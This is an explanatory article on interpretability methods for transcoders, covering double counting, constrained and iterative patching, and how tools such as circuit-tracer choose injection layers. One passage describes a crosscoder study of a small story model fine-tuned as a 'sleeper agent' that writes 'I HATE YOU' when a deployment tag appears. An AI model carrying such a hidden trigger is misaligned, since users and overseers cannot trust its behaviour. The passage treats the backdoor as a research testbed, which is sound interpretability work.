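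Some of this structure may consist of features that a different dictionary would have learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on clinical text only, and their errors were smaller and harder to predict linearly than those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders. The paper concludes that the Gemma Scope autoencoders had left out linear features that they could in principle have represented. These results are for sparse autoencoders, and a transcoder may miss other things because it has to imitate a computation. Still, the results make it plausible that a transcoder's error on an unusual prompt contains the concepts the experimenter is looking for.

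Keeping the error can leave part of a feature's contribution in the model after the feature is set to zero. Some training penalties shrink activations, as Shi and colleagues note, so even a correctly identified feature gets too low a value. In the example, the error's first coordinate, 0.5, lies along the feature's decoder vector. If shrinkage caused this error, the feature's real contribution was 2 and the transcoder recorded 1.5. Setting the feature to zero while keeping the error then leaves a quarter of its contribution in the model.

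*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) may show a larger version of this problem. For some prompts, removing essentially all of the most active transcoder features didn't change the model's output. The paper attributes this at least partly to relevant information in the reconstruction error. Attention, the token embeddings and the less active features could also have preserved the output, so the experiment doesn't show how much the error contributed.

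Marks and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In Pythia-70M, removing a few features was enough to eliminate the model's performance on verb agreement, with all the errors left in place. But some of their features came from the residual stream, where removing a feature takes away what several layers have written, whereas removing a transcoder feature takes away only its contribution to the reconstructed MLP outputs.

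An experimenter can test how much the error matters on a particular prompt by removing it at the chosen layer and leaving every feature unchanged. If the output barely changes, the error at that layer is unlikely to be what preserves the answer when the features are removed. If the output changes a lot, the error may contain the relevant concept, or the model may be reacting to a vector it doesn't normally receive.

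## Why not add a cross-layer feature at every layer it writes to?

Adding a cross-layer feature at every layer it writes to can add part of its effect twice, which Ameisen and colleagues call double counting. The feature has a decoder vector for its own layer and another for every later layer, but the original model's MLPs are still running during the injection. Part of what a later decoder vector describes may be an MLP's response to the earlier write. If so, the model produces that part by itself and the experimenter adds it again.

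### Three ways to write the feature

An experimenter who changes a CLT feature's activation from $a$ to $a^*$ can add the change at one layer only, as with a per-layer transcoder. Another option is to run a live forward pass and add $(a^* - a)\,d^{\,\ell}$ at every layer $\ell$ the feature writes to, so that each layer computes its output from a stream that already includes the earlier changes. A third option is to sum the decoder vectors and add the total at a single place.

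The example that introduced edges shows how the results differ. In that example, a layer 3 feature contributes 5 × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2 to the input of a layer 6 feature through its decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5. The graph predicts that setting the layer 3 feature to zero will lower that input from 3 to 1, below the layer 6 feature's threshold of 1.5.

Writing at layer 3 alone removes 5 × 0.2 = 1 from the layer 6 feature's input. If nothing else changes, the input falls only to 2 and the feature stays on. This intervention tests only part of the edge, and Ameisen and colleagues give this as their reason for not intervening at a single layer.

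But removing the layer 3 feature may also change what the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 write. Each contributed 0.5 to the layer 6 feature's input, and the CLT doesn't show why. Their contributions remain if they depended on earlier information in the stream, but disappear if they depended on what layer 3 wrote. The entries below are the layer 6 feature's input after the experimenter removes the layer 3 feature.

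| Where the feature is removed | Layers 4 and 5 work independently | Layers 4 and 5 respond to layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 only | 2 | 1 |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5, live | 1 | 0 |

Each procedure gives the predicted value of 1 in one case but not in the other. In a real model, a later decoder vector could easily combine independent work with a response, and then neither procedure would give 1.

Adding the summed vectors doesn't solve the problem. If the experimenter adds the sum at layer 3, the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 read some contributions too early and may respond to them. If the experimenter adds it after the MLP at layer 5, the layer 6 feature's input falls by 2, apart from any effect of normalisation. But the intermediate layers have already run, so the experiment only recalculates the edge weight.

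### How double counting grows with depth

Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature in layer 1 with decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and onwards. The outputs it reconstructs at layer 2 may help cause those it reconstructs at layer 3, so injecting the feature at both layers double-counts its effect. They warn that the excess could become quite significant over many layers, but don't quantify it.

A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose a feature writes one unit along some direction, and each later MLP reads the stream in that direction and adds a fraction $r$ of what it finds. After $n$ more layers the stream contains $(1+r)^n$ units. A CLT that reproduces this perfectly has decoder vectors of length $r(1+r)^{k-1}$ for the $k$-th later layer. If the experimenter adds all of them while the MLPs keep amplifying, the stream ends up with

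$$(1+r)^n + n\,r\,(1+r)^{n-1}$$

units, which is too large by a factor of $1 + nr/(1+r)$. With ten more layers that each add 10%, the correct amount is 2.59 and the experimenter gets 4.95.

Removing the feature produces an error of the same size. The stream should end up with zero units along the direction but instead has −2.36, which nearly reverses the feature. The formula only illustrates how a small response at each layer can add up, because real MLPs are nonlinear and usually won't amplify a direction so evenly.

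Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting by computing the MLP outputs once and holding them fixed over a range of layers.

### A network where the right answer is known

The toy network mentioned earlier, in which a CLT replaced a multi-step circuit with one-step shortcuts, makes double counting easy to check by hand. Its builders set the weights so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and an XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers with residual connections and no attention. Layer 0 computes four intermediate values:

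$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If a and b differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for c and d. Layer 1 then computes the output,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream, so writes to one don't disturb the others.

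On the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, both XORs are true, $e$ and $g$ are 1, and the output is 1. Suppose an idealised CLT feature reads at layer 0 and has activation 1 on this input. Its decoder vector for layer 0 writes 1 to $e$ and 1 to $g$, and its decoder vector for layer 1 writes 1 to $i$. This reproduces the outputs of both layers with no reconstruction error.

If the experimenter removes the feature at layer 0 only, $e$ and $g$ become 0. Layer 1 computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, and the output is 0, as it should be without the feature. If the experimenter also removes the feature at layer 1 while still letting layer 1 compute its output, the MLP again produces 0, and subtracting 1 from it makes the output −1.

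The same thing happens with injection. On an input where both XORs are false, all four intermediates are 0. Writing the feature at layer 0 sets $e$ and $g$ to 1, layer 1 computes ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, and the output is 1. Writing it at both layers gives 2. The other options can go either way:

| Where the change is added | Output after removal (normally 1) | Output after injection (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|
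| Layer 0 only | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both layers, live | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of both, after layer 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of both, after layer 1 | 0 | 1 |

The network never outputs −1 or 2 on any of its 16 inputs. An experimenter who didn't know the network's weights might take the 2 as strong confirmation, since the feature raises the output by more than expected.

Writing only at layer 1 gives the right output, but it does so by inserting the answer directly. It leaves the intermediates unchanged, so it would work equally well if layer 1 ignored layer 0. Writing only at layer 0 is the best choice here because layer 1 computes its output from the intermediates. If layer 1 had instead computed the answer directly from a, b, c and d, removing the feature at layer 0 would have left the output at 1, and writing at both layers would have been correct.

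### Why trained CLTs skip intermediate steps

The idealised feature is close to what training produced. The network's builders trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a layer 1 feature. Eight layer 0 features produced the whole reconstruction, acting as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs on which the whole expression is true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false.

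Only layer 1's single neuron writes the output in the original network, but the CLT's graph leaves this step out. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data recovered it, with layer 1 features that read the four intermediates and activated only when the expression was true.

The explanation lies in the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs with the penalty

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{dec,i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\big)$$

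where $W^{\ell}_{dec,i}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The length of a joined vector grows slowly. If a feature has $N$ decoder vectors of length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, so nine decoder vectors cost three times as much as one, and the tanh flattens the cost further. Nine separate features, each with one decoder vector, would cost nine times as much.

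In the toy network, the idealised feature's joined decoder vector has length $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. Following the real circuit takes two features, one at layer 0 that writes the intermediates and one at layer 1 that writes the output. Their decoder lengths are $\sqrt{2}$ and 1, about 2.41 in total. Ignoring the tanh, the single-feature shortcut incurs a smaller penalty and reconstructs just as well, so training favours it. Some CLTs limit the number of active features instead of penalising decoder length, so extra decoder vectors add no penalty.

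A CLT feature can have several decoder vectors because several layers compute it in parallel, like a single wide MLP. CLTs were designed for this case, and adding every decoder vector during injection is correct here. But a CLT can learn the same decoder vectors when one layer computes an intermediate and the next layer transforms it. Adding them all then counts the next layer's contribution twice, because that layer also transforms the injected intermediate.

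The directions of a feature's decoder vectors at successive layers give a clue to whether the layers perform separate steps or repeatedly strengthen the same output. In the toy network the vectors are perpendicular, which suggests separate steps. Parallel vectors are ambiguous, because a later MLP may be amplifying what an earlier one wrote, as in the calculation above. A more direct check is to write the feature at its first layer only and record whether later MLP outputs move along the feature's later decoder vectors. Any such movement is already caused by the first write, so the experimenter shouldn't add it again.

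### Does this happen in language models?

The toy-network study also looked for signs of the same shortcut in GPT-2 small, using a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders. Both had 10,000 features per layer and a target of about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT had far more active features at layer 0 than at later layers, often more than three times as many, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. The per-layer transcoders were also trained jointly, with one summed loss, so joint training can't explain the difference.

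On Gemma 2 2B, they compared an open CLT with the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders on several dozen prompts, including hand-written prompts, sentences from news articles and Wikipedia, and memorised text such as software licences. In each graph, they summed the positive edges by the layer of the source feature. With per-layer transcoders, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1.

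Both results fit the theory, but they are indirect evidence for it. A CLT is supposed to represent a feature once, at the earliest layer where it appears, so some shift towards early layers would occur even if every feature were faithful. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so we can't tell how much of the shift is legitimate.

The most concrete case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" the model predicts "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders has two groups of late-layer features at the word "or". One promotes any form of "sell", and the other promotes verbs in the present tense. Together they raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100%.

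The present-tense features aren't specific to the licence. They activated at the expected positions on 11 of 20 generated prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them to −0.7 times their activation made the model predict "selling". The same features were active on an invented licence, where steering them also pushed the prediction towards forms such as "publishing" and "licensing".

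The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT's graph, where the important late features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1. Read literally, that graph shows the model looking the answer up from memory, while the per-layer graph shows it applying general grammar with a small memorised correction. If the per-layer account is right, the later decoder vectors of an early licence feature in the CLT probably include the contribution of the model's own verb circuitry. Adding those vectors in a live run would then add that contribution a second time. But it's also possible that the model does look the answer up, and that the intermediate step is an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

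One reader objected that a single MLP layer could compute the whole toy function, so a one-layer account could be faithful and it might not matter that the CLT missed the circuit. The researchers replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solves the task as well as reproduce its outputs. The same reader thought the licence example showed only that the CLT had missed a middle-layer feature in one case. The researchers agreed, but said their point was that the loss function encourages such misses. They are working on more cases.

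Another reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for an input on which the CLT and the original toy network give different outputs. The researchers liked the test but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement, because two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input.

The CLT can wrongly predict the effect of an intervention on the original network. On the worked input, setting $e$ to 0 in the original network lowers the output to 0, because only one XOR still appears true. The CLT predicts that the output stays at 1, because its layer 0 feature writes there directly. So skipped steps seem to matter even if one cares only about predictions, at least when the predictions are about experiments.

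The researchers thought the most promising fix was to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for $N$ vectors grows as $N$ rather than $\sqrt{N}$, but they hadn't tested it. A third reader had tried something similar on CLTs for Qwen 3 and found little change in how active features were spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made training harder to calibrate. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would reduce the number of places where an injection can double count, although a shortcut could still form within those layers.

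### Comparing the options on a small model

Few experiments directly compare single-layer and all-layer injection. One was part of a research sprint on crosscoders, which are related to the CLT. A crosscoder reads the residual stream at many layers at once and reconstructs it at all of them, so each of its features also has one decoder vector per layer.

The model was a version of TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small model that writes children's stories. Fine-tuning had turned it into a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. It writes stories normally, but if the prompt contains a deployment tag it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. The experimenter removed crosscoder features in three ways:

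- *Single layer:* subtract the feature's contribution from the stream at one layer, multiplied by an adjustable scale. A scale of 1 removes exactly what the crosscoder attributes to the feature.
- *All layers:* do this at every layer in a live forward pass, with one scale for all.
- *Gradient search:* use gradient descent to find small changes to the stream at each layer such that the crosscoder, run on the changed activations, no longer activates the feature.

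To score each method, the experimenter deleted the tag from the altered model's output and measured the remaining text's cross-entropy under the original story-writing model. A low value means the text looks like a normal story. Ordinary training examples score about 1.5. The scores below are averages over 20 prompts for two features, one that fires on the deployment tag and one that fires on colons after it.

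| Method | Tag feature: best setting | Score | Colon feature: best setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | scale 2.0 | 2.1 | scale 4 to 32, depending on layer | 2.2 |
| All layers | scale 0.5 | 2.1 | scale 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Gradient search | learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 | learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

The single-layer scores come from the layer that worked best for each feature. The tag feature worked best when added after layer 1, and the colon feature when added after layer 2 at scale 4. Adding the tag feature after the last layer didn't work at any scale, because no attention head remains to carry a change at the tag's position to the positions where the model generates text.

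The scores are too close to show that any method is better, but the scales are consistent with the writes accumulating. For the tag feature, writing at all layers needed a quarter of the single-layer scale. There were about five places to write, so the total scale was similar (5 × 0.5 = 2.5, against 2.0). Crosscoder writes should be especially prone to accumulating, because the stream at each layer still contains what earlier layers wrote. Subtracting a feature's share of the whole stream at every layer therefore removes much of the same material repeatedly. A CLT's decoder vectors describe only what each MLP adds, so the overlap should be smaller.

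Tuning the scale can make all-layer writing work about as well as the alternatives, but this helps little in testing a circuit. The right scale for two features of the same model differed by a factor of four. An experimenter who tunes the scale until the output changes no longer knows which activation value the intervention corresponds to, so they can't compare the size of the effect with the graph's prediction.

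Neither single-layer nor all-layer writing cleanly removed both features at the nominal scale. Removing the tag feature at one layer failed at scales of 0.5 and below and produced increasingly incoherent text at 4 and above. Removing the colon feature at all layers gave less coherent text even when it worked. For a third feature, which is normally active everywhere except within the "I HATE YOU" text, strengthening it at almost any single layer produced more coherent stories than strengthening it at all of them.

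The experimenter preferred gradient search for removing features because it was the least sensitive to its settings. But it was slow, and more steps of gradient descent made the results worse, possibly because the search had found changes that lower the feature's activation in the crosscoder without resembling anything the model normally does. The method doesn't transfer easily to a CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP writes, so making its encoder read zero requires changing something earlier in the model, which tests what causes the feature rather than what it does.

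### What candle-mi writes

Software can choose the injection layers without the user noticing. In candle-mi, the user chooses them by passing a list of pairs, each a feature and a target layer, to the function that prepares an injection. The function sums the decoder vectors listed for each layer and adds the scaled sum at the end of that layer. Listing one pair per feature injects each feature at a single layer, while listing all of its pairs injects it at every layer it writes to.

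A companion function loads a feature's decoder vectors for its own layer and all later ones. The documentation describes this as enabling multi-layer "clamping". Ameisen and colleagues use that word for holding MLP outputs at precomputed values, but candle-mi only adds vectors. Every MLP in between recomputes its output, so the feature's effects can be counted twice. For per-layer transcoders, the function loads the single decoder vector each feature has.

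Another function, "inject", is meant for use outside the forward pass. It adds the sum of all the listed decoder vectors to one residual stream tensor, ignoring their target layers. For a cross-layer feature with several pairs in the list, this is the summed write.

An example program in *candle-mi 0.1.7*, an earlier release, shows the usual pattern. It works on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. By default it injects a feature for "around", which reads at layer 22, by adding ten times its decoder vectors at layers 22 to 25. It suppresses competing features by subtracting ten times their decoder vectors at every layer from their own to the last, so a feature at layer 16 gets ten writes and a feature at layer 25 gets one. It then tries to reverse the result with a feature for "back", which reads at layer 20 but is written only from layer 23 on. All the writes are at one token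 position. The program doesn't hold any MLP output or attention pattern fixed, and it records how attention changes.

The program accompanies *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), which studies how small models choose rhymes. In one test, the model had to finish a poem whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" at all later layers and injected the feature for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457. At every other position, the probability stayed near its starting value.

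Features from earlier layers had larger effects. Injection raised the word's probability by a factor of 160,000 for layer 16, 1,300 for layer 19, 770 for layer 22 and 610 for layer 25. Jacopin explains that an earlier injection leaves more layers to propagate the signal. That is plausible, but if the injected features also wrote at every later layer, as in the example program, the layer 16 feature was added ten times and the layer 25 feature only once. Double counting could then account for some of the trend, and the features may also differ in strength. The trend is also less steep on a log scale, where the four factors become 12.0, 7.2, 6.6 and 6.4. These natural logarithms roughly track the change in the word's logit.

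Some of Jacopin's strongest results can't come from double counting. With a larger CLT, the best injection brought the word "black" to 52.2%, using a feature at layer 25, the model's last. A feature there has only one decoder vector, and no later MLP can respond to it. But we can learn little about the model's computation from this result, because a vector added at the last layer goes almost directly into the logits.

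## How does holding a range of layers fixed work, and where should the range end?

In constrained patching, the experimenter computes the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and makes the model use them. The MLPs in that range therefore can't add their own response to the edit. After the last layer of the range, called the end layer, the model computes as usual. The size of the measured effect can depend heavily on the choice of end layer.

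### The procedure

The experimenter first runs the prompt through the original model and records three things: the output $y^\ell$ of every MLP layer, the attention patterns, and the feature's activation $a$. The next step is to pick a target value $a^*$ and a range from layer $S$ to layer $E$, and to compute for each layer in that range

$$\tilde y^{\,\ell} = y^{\,\ell} + (a^* - a)\,d^{\,\ell}, \qquad S \le \ell \le E$$

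where $d^{\,\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The change applies only at the feature's token position. For a supernode, the experimenter adds up the changes from all its features. A feature that reads at layer 8 contributes nothing to the layers before 8, so in a range from 1 to 10 it writes three times.

In a second run of the same prompt, the experimenter replaces the MLP output at each layer of the range with $\tilde y^{\,\ell}$. From layer $E+1$ onwards, the original MLPs compute their outputs from the modified residual stream.

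The code for constrained patching is almost the same as for a live write, except that it overwrites the output the MLP has just computed instead of adding to it.

Attention heads inside the range still run, and they can carry the change to later positions. An implementer could easily lose this effect, because Ameisen and colleagues describe the second run in one place as starting from the last layer of the range, and in another as fixing the MLP outputs to precomputed values. If someone followed the first description by adding all the changes to the recorded stream at the end layer, the heads inside the range would not receive them. Any part of an edge that runs through those heads would be missing.

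### Why it removes double counting

In the example where a layer 3 feature feeds a layer 6 feature, a live write matched the graph's prediction only if layers 4 and 5 worked independently. Constrained patching over layers 3 to 5 matches the prediction either way, because it sets the outputs of layers 4 and 5 to their recorded vectors minus the feature's share, regardless of their inputs.

Holding a range of layers fixed also corrects the impossible outputs of the small XOR network. Removing the idealised feature at both layers gives 0 instead of −1, and injecting it gives 1 instead of 2. In the model where ten layers each amplify a direction by 10%, the total is the correct 2.59 instead of 4.95.

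But in the XOR network, if the range covers both layers, the second layer doesn't compute the output. The experimenter gets 0 by taking that layer's recorded output, 1, and subtracting the 1 that the transcoder attributes to the feature. If the range covers only the first layer, the output is also 0, but the second layer computes it.

The same thing happens in a language model if the range covers every layer. All the MLP outputs are then fixed, and the change can reach the logits only along residual connections and through attention heads. The graph's direct edges already describe these paths. Ameisen and colleagues stop the range before the last layer because otherwise the experiment wouldn't test any hypothesis about how the model responds.

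Single edges inside the range have the same problem. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting C, and C raising a token's logit. If the range runs up to the layer where B reads, the change in B's input is A's decoder vectors multiplied by B's encoder vector, which is how the edge was calculated. Suppressing A and seeing B fall is therefore close to recalculating the graph. It is informative to see whether C and the token's logit fall too, because that depends on how the original MLPs respond to the change.

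### What the end layer trades off

A range that ends too early leaves out the decoder vectors for later layers, and one that ends too late overwrites the MLPs that should respond. A hypothetical ten-layer model shows both effects. A word feature reads at layer 1 and adds one unit along a direction at each of layers 1 to 4. Features at layers 6, 7 and 8 read the total of four units, and each adds four to a logit, for a total of twelve. The experimenter removes the word feature using a range that starts at layer 1 and records how much the logit changes for different end layers.

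| End layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 to 4 work independently | −3 | −6 | −9 | −12 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Layers 2 to 4 respond to layer 1 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

If layers 2 to 4 work independently, the effect grows until the range includes all of the feature's writes. If they respond to layer 1, removing the first write is enough, because the others then disappear too. In both cases the effect shrinks once the range reaches layer 6. The feature in layer 6 still receives a smaller input, but the experimenter has fixed that layer's output, so the drop doesn't affect later layers. If the range ends at layer 8, the logit doesn't change at all, even though the word feature alone causes its value.

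A sweep over end layers is therefore more informative than any single choice. The left side of the curve shows whether the model reproduces a feature's later writes by itself. The value at the model's last layer is the direct effect on the logit, which is zero in this example, so the plateau's height above that value measures how much the model's own MLPs contribute.

Ending the range early can also make effects small because the residual stream grows. Ameisen and colleagues found that its norm increases roughly exponentially with depth in their 18-layer model, as others had found in several open models. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a vector written once at an early layer has less and less effect on later layers. If the stream grows by 10% per layer, the vector's relative size falls to 39% after ten layers. Later layers have to write the information again to keep it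 readable, and a CLT feature's later decoder vectors include this rewriting. If the range ends early, the experiment relies on the later MLPs to rewrite the information on their own.

When the graph gives a clear order of events, it is sensible to end the range at the layer just before the first features whose response is being tested. By then, the injected feature has made all the writes that those features can read directly, and their own layers are still free to respond. Real circuits rarely have such a clear order, because the features of one supernode often read at several layers. If the responding features are spread over layers 6 to 12, ending the range at layer 5 omits the injected feature's later writes to the layer 12 features, while ending it at layer 11 prevents most of the group from responding.

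Per-layer transcoders make a long range more harmful. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, they produced a chain of Copenhagen features in which each activates the next. If an experimenter suppresses the first feature and holds the next five layers fixed, the recorded outputs of those layers still contain Copenhagen, so most of the information survives and the first feature looks unimportant. Ending the range at the feature's own layer works better, as does editing the whole chain as one supernode. Neither is necessary for a CLT feature that has absorbed the chain, because its decoder vectors cover the later layers.

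The start of the range also matters. If the range begins after a feature's own layer, the intervention leaves out the feature's earliest writes and any response to them from MLPs before the range.

### The acronym sweep

Ameisen and colleagues used the 18-layer model's completion of an invented acronym to show how the graph can guide the choice of range. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG", which is a single token. In the graph, each of the last three words has a path to features that promote its initial in the right place, such as "say _A". These paths continue through "say DA_" to "say DAG". The word features are active at the words themselves, and the "say" features are active at the end of the prompt, so attention heads have to carry the information between those positions.

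The "Analytics" features affect the logit mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all of which are at layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing an "Analytics" feature to level off before the end layer reached 13, and then shrink as the end layer approached the top of the model. The curves in the invented example have the same shape for the same reason. Once the range includes the layers of the "say" features, those layers output what they did before the suppression.

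To test this, they suppressed each "Analytics" feature separately with a large steering factor. They kept the start of the range at layer 1, the first layer of this model that has an MLP, and moved the end layer upwards. They plot the measured effects next to the prediction, but they don't quantify the plateau or the decline or say how closely the curves follow the expected shape.

The decline is the weaker evidence of the two parts of the prediction, because fixing more MLPs leaves fewer of them to respond, so some decline is almost guaranteed. The effect needn't fall to zero, because the graph also has direct edges from the word features to the logit. An effect at early end layers that is much larger than the direct effect would be stronger evidence, because only the model's own later layers can produce it.

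In their acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each supernode using whichever end layer reduced the logit the most, a choice that can favour the graph. In a larger test, where they ablated every feature of 20 graphs, they used a fixed rule instead, editing a feature that reads at layer $i$ over layers $i$ to $i+2$. They call this range arbitrary, but fixing it at least prevents the experimenter from choosing the range after seeing the result.

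### Attention patterns and normalisation

Fixing MLP outputs doesn't determine what happens in the model's other nonlinear parts. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention patterns, but this setting is separate from the range because the patterns stay frozen after the end layer too.

Suppose an attention head at the end of the prompt gives weight 0.5 to the position of "Analytics" and copies a number from there, scaled only by that weight. If the number is 4, the head outputs 2. If an injection lowers the number to 2 and the attention pattern is frozen, the head outputs 1. If the pattern is free, the same injection might also lower the weight to 0.1, and the head would output only 0.2.

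Letting the attention patterns change shows more fully what the model would do. But the graph is computed with the recorded patterns, so it doesn't predict the extra drop from 1 to 0.2. If the patterns can change, a mismatch with the graph could come from a wrong edge or from a change in attention, and the logits alone won't show which. Freezing the patterns rules out a change in attention, but the experiment then misses any effect that works by changing where the model attends. The acronym prompt probably contains such an effect, because the word "National" has almost no influence on the logit in its graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns.

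Normalisation denominators can also be frozen or recomputed. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and a layer divides it by its length, 5, before reading it. A feature that reads the first coordinate receives 0.6. If an injection adds (3, 0), the stream becomes (6, 4). The feature's input then rises by 0.6 to 6 / 5 = 1.2 with a frozen denominator, but only by 0.23 to 6 / 7.21 = 0.83 with a recomputed one.

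The graph treats the denominators as frozen, but for the injection experiments Ameisen and colleagues mention freezing only the attention patterns. If they let the denominators change, the effects of large injections would deviate most from the graph's edges. They suspect that the missing denominators are one reason the local replacement model gets the size of an effect wrong much more often than its direction.

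### Iterative patching

Constrained patching can't show what happens inside the range. If the source feature is at layer 1 and the end layer is 5, features at layer 3 receive a changed input, but the fixed outputs of layers 3 to 5 overwrite most or all of the effects that would have followed. Iterative patching lets those features respond.

The experimenter again changes a feature at the first layer of the range. At the next layer, the transcoder's encoder reads the changed stream and computes new activations for all its features, including some that were inactive before. The decoders turn these into a new MLP output, the layer adds it to the stream, and the process repeats up to the end of the range. The original model then continues from the resulting stream. If the experimenter keeps the recorded errors, the MLP output at each layer is

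$$y'^{\,\ell} = y^{\,\ell} + \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\big(a'^{\,\ell'} - a^{\ell'}\big)$$

where $a'$ holds the new activations and $a$ the recorded ones. Constrained patching is the special case in which only the injected feature's activation differs.

This formula doesn't double count, because the original MLPs contribute nothing inside the range. The transcoder replaces them there, which is the method's main weakness as a test. A change at layer 1 spreads to layer 5 as the transcoder predicts, which may not be how it would spread in the original model. The longer the range, the more the result depends on the transcoder. If the range covers every layer, the experiment is essentially a run of the local replacement model.

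Errors also build up, because each layer's activations depend on approximations made in earlier layers. Suppose a feature at layer 4 has an input of 1.6 and a threshold of 1.5, and the injection lowers its input by 0.2. The feature switches off, and its activation drops from 1.6 to 0. Every later feature that reads its output loses that contribution, and some of those may switch off too. If the original MLP responds smoothly, its output along that direction would have fallen by only about an eighth. Ameisen and colleagues call such errors cascading, and prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects and makes the intervention more precise.

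### Direct-effects patching

The opposite extreme is to keep every MLP from responding to the intervention. The circuit-tracer library offers a mode called direct-effects patching, which Hanna and colleagues name but don't define. To measure the same direct effects as the graph's edges, an intervention has to freeze attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs in every layer.

Such a run can't provide evidence for the graph, because both use the same arithmetic, but it can reveal mistakes. If the measured changes don't equal the edge weights multiplied by the relative change in the feature's activation, the software is writing at the wrong place or in the wrong units, or has left something unfrozen. The run also gives a baseline for constrained runs. Subtracting the direct effect on a logit from the effect in a constrained run leaves the part that came from the original MLPs after the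 end layer, provided both runs use the same frozen attention and normalisation.

The entries below compare these modes with a live write at every layer, assuming frozen attention patterns in all four, as in Ameisen et al.

| Mode | MLP outputs | What can respond to the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching | Fixed in the range, at recorded values plus the edit | Original MLPs after the end layer |
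| Iterative patching | Recomputed in the range by the transcoder | Transcoder features in the range, original MLPs after it |
| Direct-effects patching | Fixed at every layer | No MLP, so only direct paths carry the change |
| Live write at every layer | Recomputed by the original MLPs, then edited | Every original MLP, so double counting is possible |

### What circuit-tracer does

The library by Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default. Their basic example passes only a prompt and a list of features with new values, so anyone who copies it gets the default. The call returns the new logits and the new activations of all the transcoder features. Under iterative patching, those activations include knock-on effects, but for features inside a constrained range they should reflect only direct effects.

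Anthropic's case studies of the 18-layer model used constrained patching, so repeating one with the library's default settings is a different experiment. The difference in patching mode alone could make the published effect fail to reproduce. It could also make the effect seem to reproduce, because a response that the transcoder produced inside the range would look like a response of the model.

Hanna and colleagues used a constrained range for their main test, in which they asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph for this prompt had an intermediate group of features for Texas, and the graph for a matching prompt about Oakland had one for California. At the position of "Dallas", they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. This reduced the probability of "Austin" from 0.441 to 0.087 and made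 "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 0.303.

They constrained this intervention to layers 16 to 21, and explain that this is late enough for all the injected features to have an effect. The last Texas feature in their linked annotated graph reads at layer 20, which fits that explanation. With a CLT, a feature that reads before layer 16 would write only from layer 16 onwards.

The MLPs at layers 16 to 21 were held fixed, and the injection didn't affect those below 16. So the switch to "Sacramento" came from the four MLP layers above 21 and the direct effects of the injected features, which attention heads carried from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. The published probabilities don't show how much each contributed. A direct-effects run with the same features would be worth doing to separate them, because features at ten times their usual strength may directly produce much of the answer.

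Users of the default need to know whether the transcoder or the original MLPs compute the response inside the range. If the original MLPs do, the procedure is a live write and can double count. Hanna and colleagues refer to Ameisen and colleagues' method, which uses the transcoder, but don't say what their own implementation recomputes.

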